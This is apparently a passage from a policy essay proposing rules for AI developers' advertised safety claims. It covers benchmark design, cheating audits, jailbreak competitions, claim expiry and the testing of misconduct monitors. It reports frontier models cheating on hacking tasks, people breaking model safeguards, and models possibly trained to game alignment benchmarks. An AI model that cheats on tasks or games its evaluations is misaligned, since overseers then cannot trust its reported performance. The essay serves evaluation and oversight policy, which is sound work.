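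Each score is an average over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, which makes each scenario's score more precise but doesn't add scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, almost the same as the two Claude models. Astra's 0.8 percent could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario. The difference between these models could therefore depend on one or two choices that Gray Swan made when it wrote the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, so its poor result is much harder to explain that way.

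Other tests of cheating have produced very different figures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of all 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks. Without a warning against cheating, 37.1 percent of the successful attempts involved it. An earlier audit of records from the same benchmark by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3 percent. Both newer studies date from July, so later models may behave better. But the tasks and the thoroughness of the audit clearly make a large difference, so a claim like "cheats less than 1 percent of the time" is of little use without the name of the test.

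Kouremetis also tested the kind of simple alternative that a developer's safeguard ought to outperform. Strict written instructions not to cheat reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more after a warning.

The unit of measurement matters as much as the choice of tasks. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break the safeguards of 26 models. They succeeded in 2.8 percent of attempts, but 1,179 of them, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once. A school might care more about the share of people who succeeded than about the success rate per attempt, which a developer would rather quote.

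The tracker's headline scores compare models with each other, so they can support a claim that one model does better than its rivals, but not a claim about what a particular safeguard added. Gray Swan also has commercial interests. It works in AI security, so the developers it ranks are potential customers. Its change log also includes a result for an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version with Gray Swan's own protections. A rule that accepted such rankings as evidence should require the tester to disclose who paid for each test and whether it sells a competing product.

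Keeping questions private doesn't fully prevent developers from training models on them. When Gray Swan sends its questions to a model on a developer's servers, the developer receives and could keep them. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks. The tester should therefore write new questions for each round and report results on old and new questions separately. If a model does much better on the old questions, it has probably been trained on them.

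### What the developer publishes

Readers need the result with and without the safeguard, and enough detail to judge the difference: the exact products and settings, how the tester chose the sample, confidence intervals that account for related prompts, and the rate of over-refusal or false alarms. Cotra argues that outside scientists should be able to judge the evidence themselves without trusting the evaluator's judgement, and that this also helps them tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, on the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Transluce plans to document its working conditions with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and regulators could adopt a similar form.

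The developer should publish failed tests as well. Suppose a safeguard does nothing and the developer runs ten independent tests of it. Each has a 2.5 percent chance of producing a significant result in the safeguard's favour, so the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22 percent.

If a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the one that supports its claim, its advertisement will look well supported. Registering each test before running it makes the other nine visible. Developers may worry that rivals will quote their failures, but readers would soon distrust a company that never reported any.

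Some material is too dangerous to publish, such as working jailbreaks or detailed questions about nerve agents. The developer can give it to an outside evaluator and publish only the categories, the number of prompts and the results. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the prompts. Holding this material makes evaluators targets for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers did not access sensitive information. A regulator should limit how many people hold such files.

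Publishing failure rates might also help attackers choose a target. The risk seems modest for a product already on the market, because attackers can test it themselves, and Gray Swan already publishes these rates for dozens of models.

### When a claim expires

The soap did not change during the 48-week New York trial. AI models change much faster. For example, Gray Swan's newest reports cover five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A safety claim should therefore name the model the developer tested and lapse when a new model replaces it.

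A strict version of this rule would be unworkable because developers often adjust hosted models and would have to repeat every test after each small change. They could instead run a shorter check and keep the old claim if the new version passed. If the old version refused 91 percent of harmful requests and the new one is equally good, testing each version on about 1,100 harmful requests, unrelated to one another, would give an 80 percent chance of ruling out a fall of more than 3 percentage points (with a one-sided 5 percent error rate).

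Claims also need a fixed time limit, because attackers improve even when the model stays the same. Six months seems reasonable for claims about refusals, though that number is a guess. Monitoring claims depend more on the company's practices than on a particular release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than particular releases, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Monitoring claims could be retested on a similar schedule, and sooner if the developer moves the monitor to a new model.

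An outcome trial may take longer than the model stays on sale. A regulator could let the result carry over to a successor for a limited time if the successor has the same safeguard and does at least as well on the benchmark comparison. This is a compromise, since the new model might harm people in ways the old one didn't, but without it no developer would pay for an outcome trial.

### While the evidence is missing

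The main lesson of the deferred soap ingredients is that the default matters, because it let manufacturers delay without losing anything. For AI claims, the default should be that the developer doesn't make the claim until it has published the evidence, so that missing a deadline hurts only the company that missed it.

Developers would object that this silences them at launch, when customers most need information, but most already test a model before release, and a refusal comparison adds little time. They could still describe what a safeguard does, such as screening messages about self-harm, as long as they didn't imply that it works better than having none. The rule should also not require the regulator's approval before a claim is made, because a slow agency could block a true claim for years, as happened with European health claims.

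Claims already in use need a transition period. Companies should be allowed to keep making them for six months, which would give them time to test, as long as they state prominently that the comparison is missing. The permission should then end automatically, and the regulator should have no power to renew it. A developer with a good reason for delay would have to stop making the claim for a while, but that is a much smaller loss than taking a product off the market.

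### Small developers

A refusal test takes a small company perhaps a week of one person's time and some computing. Most firms that can train a model can manage that, but it could burden a three-person company that builds a tutoring app on another developer's model. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a child faces the same danger whatever the size of the developer. Instead, the small company could cite the larger developer's published result if it sells the same model with the same safeguards. If it changes the instructions or removes a filter, it would have to run the test again or leave the claim out.

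A shared testing service would reduce the cost further. To avoid the free riding that soap makers complained about, everyone who advertises on the basis of shared tests should contribute, and fees could rise with revenue. Outsiders can do much of the testing without the developer when anyone can download the model. For example, METR has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement.

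### A model clause and two examples

The order against Workado is a useful starting point because it requires the company to hold reliable evidence when it makes a claim. Under the order, the FTC also receives a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three. The following clause would add a baseline, publication and an expiry date:

1. A developer may not promote an AI product with a factual claim about safety unless it holds reliable evidence for the claim at the time. System cards and research papers count as promotion only when the developer uses them to sell a product.
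2. For a claim about how well a safeguard works, the evidence must compare the product as sold with a baseline that the developer registered before the test. A claim of less harm requires an outcome measure.
3. By the day it makes the claim, the developer must publish the baseline, the sample, the results with 95 percent intervals, the over-refusal or false alarm rate, and every registered test, including failures. It may withhold dangerous details that an outside evaluator has checked.
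4. If the claim concerns children or serious physical harm, an evaluator whom the regulator assigns must repeat the test first.
5. The claim expires after six months, or when the developer makes a change that could affect the result, unless the developer publishes a new test. The regulator may not extend this period.

In the invented example used earlier, a developer advertises that "Our safeguard refuses 91 percent of harmful requests". The same model refused 88 percent without the safeguard, and the interval for the gain ran from −2.2 to 8.2 percentage points after allowing for reworded prompts, so the developer lacks reliable evidence that the safeguard caused any increase. It could advertise that "the chatbot refused 91 percent of harmful requests in our test, and 88 percent without the added safeguard", with a note that the difference could be due to chance. It would also have to publish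 the half-point rise in over-refusal. If the requests included questions about weapons, an assigned evaluator would have to repeat the test before the advertisement ran. To credit the safeguard with the gain, the developer would need a larger test with more varied requests.

Suppose a company advertises that its monitor "catches 95 percent of misconduct". In testing, the monitor caught 57 of 60 planted cases, giving a confidence interval of about 86 to 99 percent, while a simple monitor caught 54. The company runs its monitor on 80 percent of its agents' activity. Even if misconduct is spread evenly and the 95 percent figure is exactly right, the monitor would flag only 76 percent of all misconduct, so the advertisement is misleading. The company could truthfully say that the monitor "caught 57 of 60 planted cases and runs on 80 percent of our agents' activity", and publish the false alarm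 rate and the simple monitor's result. It could not claim to beat the simple monitor based on a difference of three cases. When it moved its agents to a new model, it would have to drop the claim until it had tested the monitor on new planted cases.
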